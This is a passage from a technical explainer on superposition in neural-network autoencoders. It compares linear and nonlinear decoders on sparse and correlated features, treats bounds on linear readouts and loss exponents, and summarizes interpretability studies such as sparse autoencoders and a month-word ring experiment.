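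The circle needs both extra layers. With a linear decoder, all reconstructions lie on a line. With a linear encoder, the bottleneck holds only the position along one axis, which is the same for a point on the upper half of the circle and its mirror image on the lower half. If the points are evenly spread, the best guess for the other coordinate is always 0, so even a perfect decoder does no better than PCA. Sparse features are easier because a linear encoder keeps most of the information the decoder needs.

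### Sparse data through one-bit units

In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024), Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear decoders on the same sparse data. Each feature was 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1/p, so its overall variance was 1 at every p. The encoder kept only the signs of m weighted sums. They chose the sign function partly because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so the network can't imitate a linear one by using small weights.

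With a linear decoder, they proved that gradient descent on large networks ignores the sparsity. The weights follow the same path as on dense Gaussian data, and the loss per feature approaches

1 − 2r/π, where r = m/n,

whatever the value of p. For r = 0.5, this is 0.68, compared with a PCA error of 0.5. The encoder ends up as a random rotation that spreads every feature over all the hidden units. The proof works by showing that, with so many features, the effect of which ones happen to be zero averages out.

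A linear decoder can do better on other data, but only when the data are dense. If the nonzero values are all ±1/√p, giving each of m features its own hidden unit results in a loss of 1 − rp, which is lower than the random rotation's loss when p is above 2/π (about 0.64). At p = 1 the loss is 1 − r, the same as the PCA error. In experiments at p = 0.8, the loss first levelled off at the random rotation's value and only later dropped to that of the better solution.

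Kögler and colleagues then added a function f after the linear readout, with three adjustable parameters. The learned weights kept the same structure, but on sparse data the loss fell below 1 − 2r/π. Their analysis explains why. In a large network of this kind, each readout behaves like

μxᵢ + σg,

where g is standard Gaussian noise independent of xᵢ, μ = r√(2/π) and σ² = r(1 − 2r/π). The first term is the signal and the second contains the interference. The best f returns the average value of xᵢ given the readout. For dense Gaussian features this average is proportional to the readout, so f has nothing to add. For sparse features it is a filter.

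When r = 1 and p = 0.1, the best linear estimate multiplies every readout by 0.80, so it turns a readout of 0.5 into 0.40 and a readout of 3 into 2.39. The best f turns 0.5 into 0.02 and 3 into 3.56, because a readout of 0.5 is almost certainly noise and a readout of 3 almost certainly comes from an active feature.

A deeper decoder lowered the loss further. It passes the filtered estimates back through the encoder's matrix, combines the result with the original signs and corrects the estimates. Subtracting estimated interference failed in the triangle because the linear estimates contained the same interference as the readouts, but here f removes much of it first. With 500 features at p = 0.3, three decoding layers came close to the lowest error that any decoder could achieve with that kind of encoder. An ordinary deep network used as the decoder did no better than f alone, which Kögler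 and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of training it.

The results also held for CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs, rescaled so that all directions had equal variance and then masked by setting random pixels to zero. With a linear decoder, the loss matched the formula for dense Gaussian data. With f added, the loss was lower on the masked images than on the unmasked ones.

### Why sparse autoencoders are not a counterexample

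Researchers use sparse autoencoders, which have linear decoders, to recover superposed features from trained networks. In the standard form, given in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear map, a bias and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU produce the hidden values, and a second linear map with a bias reconstructs the input. This resembles the arrangement that cannot reconstruct the input with less error than PCA.

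A sparse autoencoder takes as input the hidden vector h of another network, which has m numbers, and its own hidden layer is typically much wider than h. It therefore has no bottleneck, and the PCA bound on its reconstruction error is zero. It estimates the features with its hidden values, which it computes by applying a nonlinearity to linear readouts of h. The nonlinearity thus comes after the bottleneck where the superposition occurs, as it does in the toy models.

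For the antipodal pair, the sparse autoencoder's only input is h = x₁ − x₂. With two hidden units, it can compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), which equal x₁ and x₂ unless both features are active. The decoder recovers h exactly by subtracting the second value from the first. It can be linear because h is a weighted sum of the features.

Without the ReLUs, the two hidden values would be h and −h. Half their difference is h, so the reconstruction would still be perfect, but neither value would match a feature. With the ReLUs, at most one hidden value is nonzero at a time. Sparse autoencoders therefore need something that encourages sparsity, either a penalty on active units or a rule such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest hidden values.

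Even with such a rule, a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for inputs that vary only along a single direction v. If k is at least 2, a TopK autoencoder can use two decoder directions at equal angles on opposite sides of v. When both units are equally active, the components perpendicular to v cancel and the sum lies along v. At an angle of 80 degrees, each decoder direction has an inner product of only 0.17 with v. A second autoencoder can use a pair of directions at the same angle but in a different plane, so that their inner products with the first pair have magnitude 0.03. Both autoencoders have zero reconstruction error, and neither has a unit that points along v.

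## How the measure of error changes the answer

Under squared error, linear readouts of m numbers can explain at most m features' worth of variance. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear readouts can access exponentially many features in m dimensions. The two theorems are compatible because they apply different standards of accuracy, and a readout can easily meet one and fail the other.

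### A guarantee for every sparse input

Garg and colleagues keep the linear encoder, h = Wx, and give each feature a readout vector vᵢ of its own, which need not equal the feature direction wᵢ. The values of the features lie between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are nonzero. The readouts succeed if

|vᵢ·h − xᵢ| < ε

for all n features on every such input. (Here ε is an absolute error, not a tolerance on R².) The condition involves no probabilities, so one bad combination of active features is enough to violate it.

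For a fixed ε, about k² log n dimensions suffice with linear readouts. Garg and colleagues also prove that any choice of W and readout vectors needs at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions, so the two bounds nearly match. With k fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Classical results on compressed sensing show that nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions to recover every k-sparse input exactly. Doubling k roughly doubles that width, but roughly quadruples the width needed for linear readouts.

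To compare this with the budget of m, suppose that each input has k active features, chosen at random, with values of 1 or −1 at random. The features are then uncorrelated, and each has variance k/n. The budget implies that the mean squared error, averaged over features, is at least

(k/n)(1 − m/n).

The guarantee of Garg and colleagues only keeps the squared error below ε². When ten features out of a billion are active, the variance is 10⁻⁸, but ε = 0.5 permits a squared error of up to 0.25, which is 25 million times larger. A readout can therefore meet the guarantee and still have a far higher squared error than a constant guess of 0. The constant guess has a tiny squared error but fails the guarantee on every input with an active feature, because it is off by 1 there.

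The two theorems could conflict only if ε² were below about k/n. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound assuming that ε² is above 5k³/n, and in that range the variance budget imposes no constraint.

### How the two bounds arise

The proof that k² log n dimensions suffice uses the same unit vector to store a feature and to read it out. If every pair of vectors has an inner product smaller than ε/k in absolute value, then k active features change a readout by less than k · ε/k = ε.

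Random vectors have this property in enough dimensions. Let every entry be 1/√m or −1/√m with equal chance. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of m random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some choice of vectors works for all of them once

m > 4 ln n / μ², where μ = ε/k.

For k = 10 and ε = 0.5, this gives about 33,000 dimensions for a billion features, and a thousand times as many features would need only 11,000 more. But the formula is useless for small n. For 10,000 features, it gives 14,700 dimensions, which is more than one per feature.

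The lower bound is harder to prove because overlapping feature directions don't always cause interference. To show this, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add a multiple of one fixed vector to every feature direction and the same multiple of another fixed vector to every readout vector. If the multiple is 3, all the feature directions have cosines of about 0.9 with each other, and so do all the readout vectors. The two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they hardly affect the readouts, although the construction needs more dimensions to keep the errors equally small. A proof therefore can't rule out an arrangement just by showing that its feature directions are nearly parallel.

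The n × n matrix with entries vᵢ·wⱼ has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1. Suppose some readout vᵢ had |vᵢ·wⱼ| > ε/k for 2k other features j. At least k of these entries would have the same sign. Setting those k features to 1 and all others to 0 would make the readout of feature i, which is off, exceed ε in absolute value. Every row must therefore have fewer than 2k such off-diagonal entries.

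We can draw a graph with one point per feature and join two features if either disturbs the other's readout by more than ε/k. The graph has few edges, so by Turán's theorem it contains at least n/(4k + 1) points with no edges between them. The part of the matrix for these features is close to an identity matrix. Alon proved that an r × r matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of at most δ elsewhere has rank at least about log r/(δ² log(1/δ)). Taking δ near ε/k and r near n/(4k) gives the stated lower bound on m.

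### A fixed set of active features

The second factor of k comes from demanding success on every combination of active features. Vompa fixes the active set first and then draws the feature directions at random from the unit sphere. The readout is again the inner product with the feature's own direction. Without noise, every readout is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

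m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For 10,000 features, ten of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,160 dimensions instead of 14,700.

The inner product of a random unit vector with any other unit vector has variance 1/m, so s interfering features of value 1 contribute a variance of s/m. The probability that their sum reaches t in absolute value is at most 2exp(−mt²/(2s)), and summing this bound over the n features gives the formula. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten active features out of 10,000, and a guarantee that covers all of them at once requires the failure probability for each choice to be smaller by that factor. The logarithm of the number of choices is roughly proportional to k, so the required m again grows roughly as k².

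A Gaussian approximation to the interference closely predicted the failure rate where failures were rare, in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting. The theorem assumes that feature directions are spread evenly and chosen independently of which features are active. Trained networks are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

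### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

Suppose that n = 10,000 features share m = 1,000 dimensions along random unit directions. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p = 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so about ten are active at a time. The readout of feature i is then

rᵢ = xᵢ + interference,

where the interference has a variance of about 10/1,000 = 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

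A threshold at 0.5 lies five standard deviations from both 0 and 1. When exactly ten features are active, it classifies all 10,000 features correctly on about 99.7 percent of inputs. Most mistakes come from inputs with fifteen or twenty active features. Averaged over all inputs, about six decisions in a million are wrong.

The same readout does about ten times worse than a constant guess when measured by squared error. Its mean squared error per feature is the interference variance, 0.01. Always guessing the feature's mean of 0.001 gives an error of p(1 − p), or about 0.001. The constant guess does better because it is off by almost 1 on only one input in a thousand, while the readout has an error on every input, usually about 0.1.

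Rescaling helps only a little. The feature has a variance of about 0.001, and the interference has ten times as much, so the squared correlation between the feature and its readout is 1/11. The best multiple of the readout therefore explains about 9 percent of the feature's variance. That multiple is also 1/11, which means that an active feature comes out at about 0.09 instead of 1. In general, the fraction explained is

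1/(1 + (n − 1)/m),

which doesn't depend on p. Sparser features make the threshold more reliable, because fewer of them interfere at once, but they do nothing for the linear estimate.

The budget allows an average R² of at most m/n = 0.1, or a total of 1,000 over all 10,000 features. The rescaled readouts total about 909. A linear decoder that uses the best combination of hidden values for each feature reaches the full 1,000. Spreading the directions more evenly wouldn't fix the raw readout either. Its squared error would still be at least 0.009 per feature, by the bound that Shi and colleagues give for unit-length directions.

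Setting each readout to 1 if it exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise reduces the squared error to about 0.000006. Each feature then has an R² of about 0.994, and the total over all features is about 9,940.

The example doesn't meet the standard of Garg and colleagues for k = 10, because it fails on some inputs. For any feature, consider the ten others whose directions have the largest inner products with its own, which average about 0.11. If exactly these ten are active, the readout is about 1.06 although the feature is off. Random inputs almost never contain this combination, so it has little effect on the average error or Vompa's bound.

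### Why a bias and an activation barely help in the worst case

A threshold improved the squared error by a factor of more than a thousand, but Garg and colleagues prove that it can't improve the worst case by much. They consider features that are 0 or 1 and require only that a threshold on each linear readout separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. For this to work on every input with at most k active features, where k is below √n, the number of dimensions must be at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k).

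The argument changes only slightly. We can rescale each readout vector so that vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. A feature that is active alone then has a readout of 1, so its threshold must be below 1. If k other features each add more than 1/k to that readout, it exceeds 1 even though the feature is off. The graph argument shows that such a group, or a similar group with negative interference, exists whenever there are too few dimensions.

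The result extends to a bias and any increasing activation function, such as a sigmoid, applied to each readout separately. Suppose σ(vᵢ·h + bᵢ) is positive exactly when feature i is active. An increasing function never reverses the order of two numbers, so vᵢ·h must be larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A threshold on vᵢ·h would therefore work just as well. The same reasoning applies to a ReLU, even though it is flat for negative numbers.

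An activation function can lower the squared error. In the 10,000-feature example, the inactive readouts scatter around 0 and the active ones around 1. The active readouts are almost always higher than the inactive ones, but the scatter around 0 adds a lot of squared error because so many features are inactive. The output 2·ReLU(rᵢ − ½) removes nearly all of that scatter. The factor of 2 enlarges the interference that remains on active features, but the mean squared error still falls to about 0.00004 and R² rises to about 0.96. The activation moves the outputs closer to the true values without separating any inputs that were mixed up before.

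The cubing decoder of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also achieves such gains when p is above 1/m³. With more than m³ features, it can reduce the squared error by at least a constant times mp^(1/3). This is larger than the linear gain by a factor of order p^(−2/3), so the advantage grows as the features become sparser. For p well above 1/m³, however, their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the exact size of the best gain is unknown.

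A decoder can get past the worst-case limit on linear access only by combining the readouts of different features nonlinearly. Compressed sensing does this, and so does a modified sparse autoencoder that Vompa tested. The autoencoder estimates the active features, subtracts their contribution from the hidden vector, reads the remainder, corrects its estimates and keeps the k largest. On activations from the image model CLIP, with k = 32, sixteen rounds of correction raised the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, it stayed near 0.999. Replacing the language model's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.13 after sixteen rounds and by 0.10 with no correction, so correction doesn't always help.

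A network can have access to exponentially many features without reading them all. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer can apply only as many linear readouts as it has neurons.

### Scoring only the active features

In the example, almost all of the raw readout's squared error came from inactive features. If the loss leaves those errors out, sharing adds very little to it, even for a linear model.

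An extreme version picks one active feature on each input as the target and scores only the output for that feature. A small experiment used this loss to train a tied linear model with two hidden dimensions on 100 features. The target had a value between 0 and 1, and at least one other feature was almost always active, with a value of at most 0.1. When each feature was tested alone after training, the largest output belonged to the right feature for 31 of the 100. Training with only the target active raised that number above 50.

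So the model did, in a limited sense, keep dozens of features distinguishable in two dimensions, but a low loss alone wouldn't have shown that. Suppose only the target is active and all 100 features share the direction (1, 0). The hidden vector is then (xₜ, 0), where xₜ is the target's value, and every output equals xₜ. The loss is zero, yet you can't tell from the outputs which feature was active. One dimension would therefore be enough for zero loss with any number of features. If active features always had the value 1, even that dimension would be unnecessary, because a bias of 1 on every output would give zero loss.

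Spreading the 100 directions evenly around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, also gives a loss of zero when only the target is active. The right output is now the largest, but its two neighbours reach 99.8 percent of its value. When background features are also active, the circle gives a lower loss. If the background features all share the target's direction, they add to its output at full strength, and a bias can remove only the average of what they add. Around the circle, the squared inner products average about ½, so the remaining variance is about half as large.

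The arrangement fails when even two features are strongly active. If their directions are 72 degrees apart and both have value 1, their sum points exactly between them, along the direction of a third feature. That feature is off, but its readout is 1.62, higher than the 1.31 for each active feature. The training data never contained such inputs, because the background features were too weak.

Under ordinary squared error, the circle does far worse than a model that always outputs zero. When a single feature is active with value 1, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs add up to 49, while the zero model has an error of 1. The experiment avoids this penalty because its loss uses information about which output to look at. Someone who already knows which feature to read can tolerate far more interference than someone who has to find out. Testing for the largest output is another nonlinear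 step outside the model, and softmax, covered in a later section, makes a similar comparison.

Other losses lie between these two. In the 10,000-feature example, suppose errors on inactive features count a tenth as much as errors on active ones. The best multiple of the random-direction readout is then about ½, which gives a loss of about 0.0005 per feature. Storing 1,000 features exactly and using the best constant for the others gives a loss of about 0.0009. With full weight on the inactive features, both options give about 0.0009. Reducing that weight therefore favours sharing, even though the model is still linear.

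### Raising the error to a higher power

Changing the exponent can have the same effect without ignoring any feature. One error of size 1 and a hundred errors of size 0.1 have the same total squared error. If the loss uses fourth powers, the hundred small errors total only 0.01. Dropping a feature causes rare, large errors, and sharing dimensions causes frequent, small ones, so a higher exponent favours sharing.

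The antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, shows where the balance tips. For very rare features, its linear estimates are about h/2 and −h/2, and both are wrong by ½ when only one feature is active. Inputs with both active hardly matter, so the average loss with exponent q is about

2p · 2 · (½)^q = p · 2^(2−q).

When features are very rare, storing only the first feature gives an error of about p for any exponent q. Sharing gives the same error at q = 2, a lower error for larger exponents, and a higher error for smaller ones. The exponent q = 2 corresponds to squared error, the case in which linear models gain nothing from superposition.

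The larger example behaves the same way. The table below gives the average loss per feature for several ways of producing the outputs. Each constant minimizes the given loss.

| Output for each feature | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0010 | 0.00075 |
| 1,000 features exact, constants for the rest | 0.0009 | 0.00068 |
| Raw readout | 0.0100 | 0.00033 |
| Readout times 1/11 | 0.0009 | 0.00068 |
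| Readout times 0.6 | 0.0038 | 0.00007 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

Under fourth-power loss, even the raw readout is better than storing 1,000 features exactly. Multiplying it by 0.6 makes it more than nine times better. This requires no nonlinearity, so training a linear autoencoder on fourth powers would strongly favor superposition.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports how the loss exponent affects trained networks. The network studied must output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features using only 50 hidden ReLU neurons, which is harder than copying its input. Each feature is nonzero with probability 0.02, and nonzero values are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The decoder is linear and has no bias.

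When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. The bound for linear decoders explains why. The 100 target outputs are independent and have equal variance, so no network of this width can have a squared error more than about 1 percent lower than this solution's.

When trained on the fourth power of the error, the network instead computed all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each feature's squared error on inputs where the feature was positive, then divided the standard deviation of these 100 errors by their mean. This ratio is about 1 if half the errors are zero and the other half are equal, and squared-error training gave 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, with almost no variation across ten training runs. This measure leaves out inputs where the feature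 is inactive, so the low errors don't contradict the bound on total squared error.

The network trained on fourth powers of the error represents each feature with a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of ten to twelve features. A feature's incoming weights are about 0.34 for neurons in its code and about −0.02 for the others. The decoder nearly matches a rescaled pseudoinverse of the encoder (the pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder). To test whether the codes identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output.

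Given the codes, three numbers describe most of the network: a weight for neurons in a code, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the decoder. A network built from these numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while one that computes half the features and ignores the rest has 28 times the trained network's loss. The choice of codes matters little, provided that they overlap as little as possible. Codes designed to have small overlaps reached 1.12 times the trained loss, compared with 1.67 times or more for codes that were not adjusted to reduce overlap.

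The outputs are too small by a consistent factor, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. This is the same compromise as multiplying the readout by 0.6 in the example, which adds some error on the active feature but reduces interference on all the others.

Shi and colleagues contrast this network with ReLU autoencoders, in which features share dimensions even under squared error. They caution against concluding that computing features always needs a different loss from storing them. The position of the nonlinearity is enough to explain the difference, because the autoencoders have a ReLU after the readout and this network does not.

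In 2025, Braun and colleagues built an earlier version of the network that seemed to beat the half-and-half solution under squared error. It had a residual connection, which adds the input directly to the output. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this was equivalent to training a plain network on the targets ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. The mixing had made the target outputs correlated, and the trained weights concentrated on the 50 leading eigenvectors of M.

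## Correlated features, where principal components already share directions

Sharing dimensions doesn't help a linear model when its features are uncorrelated. Correlation can make sharing worthwhile, as it did for the pair with correlation 0.6, although an error of 0.4 remained. When features depend on each other more strongly, the error can disappear, and a linear autoencoder then reconstructs more features than it has hidden dimensions.

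### Three features in two dimensions

Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a third feature depend on them:

x₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

It also has variance 1. The covariance matrix of the three has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction q = (1, 1, −√2)/2, along which the data never vary, because x₁ + x₂ − √2x₃ is always 0. Two dimensions therefore hold all the variance. The best map is the projector that removes q, which is I − qqᵀ:

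| Output | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x̂₁ | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| x̂₂ | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| x̂₃ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The entries of 0.35 are √2/4. In a tied model these numbers are the inner products of the feature directions. None is zero, so every feature overlaps both of the others. The directions of x₁ and x₂ are about 109 degrees apart, and that of x₃ lies midway between them.

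The first row multiplies x₁ by only 0.75. The rest of the output is interference:

−¼x₂ + (√2/4)x₃ = −¼x₂ + ¼(x₁ + x₂) = ¼x₁.

The two contributions from x₂ cancel, leaving exactly the missing quarter of x₁. The second row works the same way. In the third row, x₁ and x₂ together contribute (√2/4)(x₁ + x₂), which is the missing half of x₃.

The interference also cancels in the output for an inactive feature. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, then x₃ is 0.71 and the second output is −0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0, which leaves nothing for a ReLU to remove.

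The diagonal entries still add up to 2, but they no longer equal the R² values, which are all 1 and total 3. The limit of m on total R² applies only to uncorrelated features. For correlated features of variance 1, the total R² can reach the sum of the m largest eigenvalues of Σ, which here is 2 + 1 = 3.

### Constructive interference

Prieto and colleagues describe the general case. If a tied linear model has learned the projector P, its output for feature i is Pᵢᵢxᵢ plus interference. Writing eᵢ for the error xᵢ − x̂ᵢ gives

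interference = (1 − Pᵢᵢ)xᵢ − eᵢ.

This is only a rearrangement, and it holds for uncorrelated features too. Correlation changes the size of eᵢ. When Σ has rank m or less, the error is zero, so the interference is exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction doesn't supply. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive.

Real data rarely have exactly low rank, so the interference usually helps only partly. In the example with correlation 0.6, every entry of the projector is ½, so it reconstructs x₁ as ½x₁ + ½x₂. The interference term ½x₂ equals the missing ½x₁ minus an error of (x₁ − x₂)/2, which shrinks as x₂ follows x₁ more closely.

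Their definition of superposition, which requires both overlap and recovery to within a tolerance ε, allows for this case. A feature is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder recovers it to that tolerance, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder can. The three features above are in linear superposition at any tolerance. At ε = 0.1, the antipodal pair at p = 0.05 is in non-linear superposition, because the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 0.95 and the best linear decoder reaches 0.5.

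Neither definition requires more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that a set of m or fewer overlapping features can qualify. They separately measure the number of recovered features per dimension, which they call the packing degree. It is 1.5 in the three-feature example.

### A ring of twelve features

A linear autoencoder can compress features only by using their correlations. Prieto and colleagues tested whether a model with a ReLU, which could filter interference instead, would use them too. They trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on 12 binary features that represent the months of the year. To make each sample, their program picks a month, adds a little noise to its position on the calendar circle, and switches each feature on with a probability that falls with distance from the resulting position.

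At the paper's default settings, the chosen month is on with probability 0.95, each neighbouring month with probability 0.91, and the opposite month with probability 0.001. About four of the twelve months are on at once, so the data are not especially sparse.

The covariance between two months depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are sine and cosine waves around the ring. The top two are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle, so a two-dimensional bottleneck places the feature directions on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. Each direction has a squared length of 1/6, so a month's reconstruction includes only a sixth of its own value, and the rest must come from the other months. At the default settings, these two components explain about 65 percent of the variance.

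The linear model learned the top m principal components at every width. The ReLU model did the same for m below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it instead arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. At m = 12, both models gave every feature its own dimension, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

Six dimensions are exactly enough for six opposite pairs of months, and the correlations make the error of this arrangement unusually low. The pairs benefit from negative correlations between opposite months, whereas the circle benefits from positive correlations. Each month is on in about 36 percent of samples. Two independent features that common would coincide in 13 percent of samples, and the simple ReLU decoder for antipodal pairs would do worse than dropping one of them. Opposite months coincide in only about 0.5 percent of samples, and the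 decoder makes an error only on those. Six pairs therefore have a total squared error of about 0.06, compared with 0.47 for the best linear map of the same width.

The same comparison gave similar results for features arranged along a figure of eight and over a sphere. The linear and ReLU models had similar weights at two and three dimensions but diverged at larger widths.

### Words that occur together

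For the larger experiment, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each word is a feature, and each sample is 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in the sample. They trained tied ReLU autoencoders on 1.6 million samples.

January occurs near February and December more often than near August, so the month words have roughly the same ring-shaped correlations as the artificial data. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their top two principal components. The directions for seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. "December" therefore adds to the output for "Christmas", while a text that mentions every month adds almost nothing, because contributions from opposite sides of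 the circle cancel.

Prieto and colleagues then trained a separate linear decoder on the hidden values. It recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two month directions were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. But this doesn't establish that interference contributes much to the result. Months are common words, and a linear decoder would also recover a word that had a dimension almost to itself. In a model with 800 dimensions, 522 words were in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, using an R² threshold of 0.5. The 522 were the most frequent words, and there were fewer of them than dimensions.

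Comparing words alone and in context gives better evidence that interference can help. If it only did harm, the model would reconstruct a word best when no other word was present. But "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have an R² above 0.5 on real text and close to zero when each word appears alone. In 81 percent of the test samples that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improve its reconstruction. The two mechanisms work together here, because when those surrounding words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU keep its output at zero.

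The directions of correlated features can also form meaningful clusters when the model hardly represents those features. At 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered by topic, and the science cluster contained separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Words with an R² below 0.3 clustered too. The model places such a word near words it often appears with but doesn't keep enough information to tell whether that word was present, so a meaningful position is poor evidence that a feature can be recovered.

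Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that the circle follows from word statistics. They studied word embeddings, which are trained on how often pairs of words occur together. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the embedding is a set of sine and cosine waves, as it is for the artificial ring. The circle survived at moderate embedding dimensions even after they removed every sentence that contained two month names. Many other words also vary with the season, so how often each month occurs with those words is enough to place it on the circle.

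Circles also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, on data in which no pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other. The embeddings of the numbers still contained circles, because the network used their sines and cosines to do the addition. The network had 94 percent accuracy with only the subspace containing those values, and 3 percent when that subspace was removed. Attributing a circle to constructive interference therefore requires checking that the features occur together in that pattern.

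### Why weight decay favours the linear solution

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, penalises |W|², which differs greatly between the two mechanisms. A model that filters interference with a ReLU has to keep each feature at nearly full strength through its own direction, so each direction needs a length of about 1. If the model represents all n features, |W|² is about n. A model that projects onto the principal subspace can use shorter directions because correlated features supply part of each signal. Its |W|² is the trace of P, which is m.

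In the three-feature example, the squared lengths are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which sum to 2. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for filtering and 800 for projection. In the ring of twelve with six dimensions, |W|² is 12 for opposite pairs and 6 for the projector. The pairs' squared error is about 0.41 lower, so a penalty of more than roughly 0.07 per unit of |W|² would favour the projector if the weights in both solutions stayed fixed.

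The text experiments fit this argument. The topic clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but reappeared at 800 when training included weight decay. The evidence comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of the word directions, which show clustering but don't measure how much of each output comes from interference. Prieto and colleagues also say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

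### Correlated pairs that collapse

Elhage and colleagues had already trained ReLU models on correlated features, with a less encouraging result. Their models had two hidden dimensions and six features, grouped into three pairs. The features in a pair were always zero together or active together, but their values when active were independent.

When the features were very sparse, the model arranged them in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the two directions in each pair converged. The model then stored the sum of the two features, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2.

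If the features are uniform between 0 and 1 when active, and active half the time, their correlation is 0.6. As in the running example, each then has an R² of 0.8 and counts as recovered at a tolerance of 0.2. But the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same sum, so they produce the same hidden value. The hidden value indicates that the pair is active and roughly how strongly, but it contains no information about the difference between the two features, so no decoder can determine which is larger, despite the high R².

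Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to how the variance is spread across the principal components. In the pairs, dropping any component loses a substantial share of the variance. In the three-feature example, the dropped component carries no variance, and the three directions stay distinct.

Elhage and colleagues described an order of preference in how the model arranges correlated features. Given enough room, it puts them on perpendicular directions. With less room, it puts them close together so that any interference is positive, and with even less, it merges them. Features that rarely occur together end up opposite each other. They concluded that principal component analysis and superposition are complementary strategies, with principal component analysis better suited to correlated features and superposition to sparse ones. In their usage, merging features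 is therefore an alternative to superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues classify this kind of overlap as a form of superposition.

### Inputs that break the pattern

Constructive interference works only when the features follow the correlations in the training data. In the three-feature example, suppose an input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0. The training data contained no such input, because x₃ is 0.71 whenever x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model outputs the first column of the table, (0.75, −0.25, 0.35), which underestimates the active feature and gives the two inactive features nonzero values. If only x₃ is active, with value 1, its output is 0.5.

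For an input x, the squared error is (q·x)², which is ¼ in the first case and ½ in the second.

A better decoder couldn't fix this in general. The input (1, 1, 0) has only the first two features and (0, 0, √2) has only the third, but they differ by a multiple of q, so they have the same hidden vector. The model reconstructs both as (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), and any other decoder would also give both the same output.

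The word model shows a milder form of the same effect. "Christmas" is common enough to have a fairly long direction of its own, but when it appears alone, its output is only 0.2 instead of 1. Words that usually appear with it, such as "December", raise the output. The unit "mbar" normally appears in weather reports. Its context helps the model reconstruct it in every test sample, and the model cannot reconstruct it in an unusual context. The negative bias that prevents false positives makes this worse because it also cancels a weak signal from the word itself.

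### Whether this counts as superposition

The three-feature autoencoder superposes its features under Prieto and colleagues' definition, because the features' directions overlap and a linear decoder recovers all of them. It also fits Elhage and colleagues' informal description that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". Their claim that linear models never superpose features relied on the features varying independently.

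The opposing view counts only quantities that can vary independently. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that m bits can store only m features if every combination of them is possible. Storing more requires limits on which combinations occur, and a nonlinearity to retrieve the features. In the three-feature data, x₁ and x₂ can take any pair of values, but x₃ is a weighted sum of them, so the two-dimensional bottleneck holds only two independent quantities. Likewise, m numbers are enough to specify each sample in any data of rank m.

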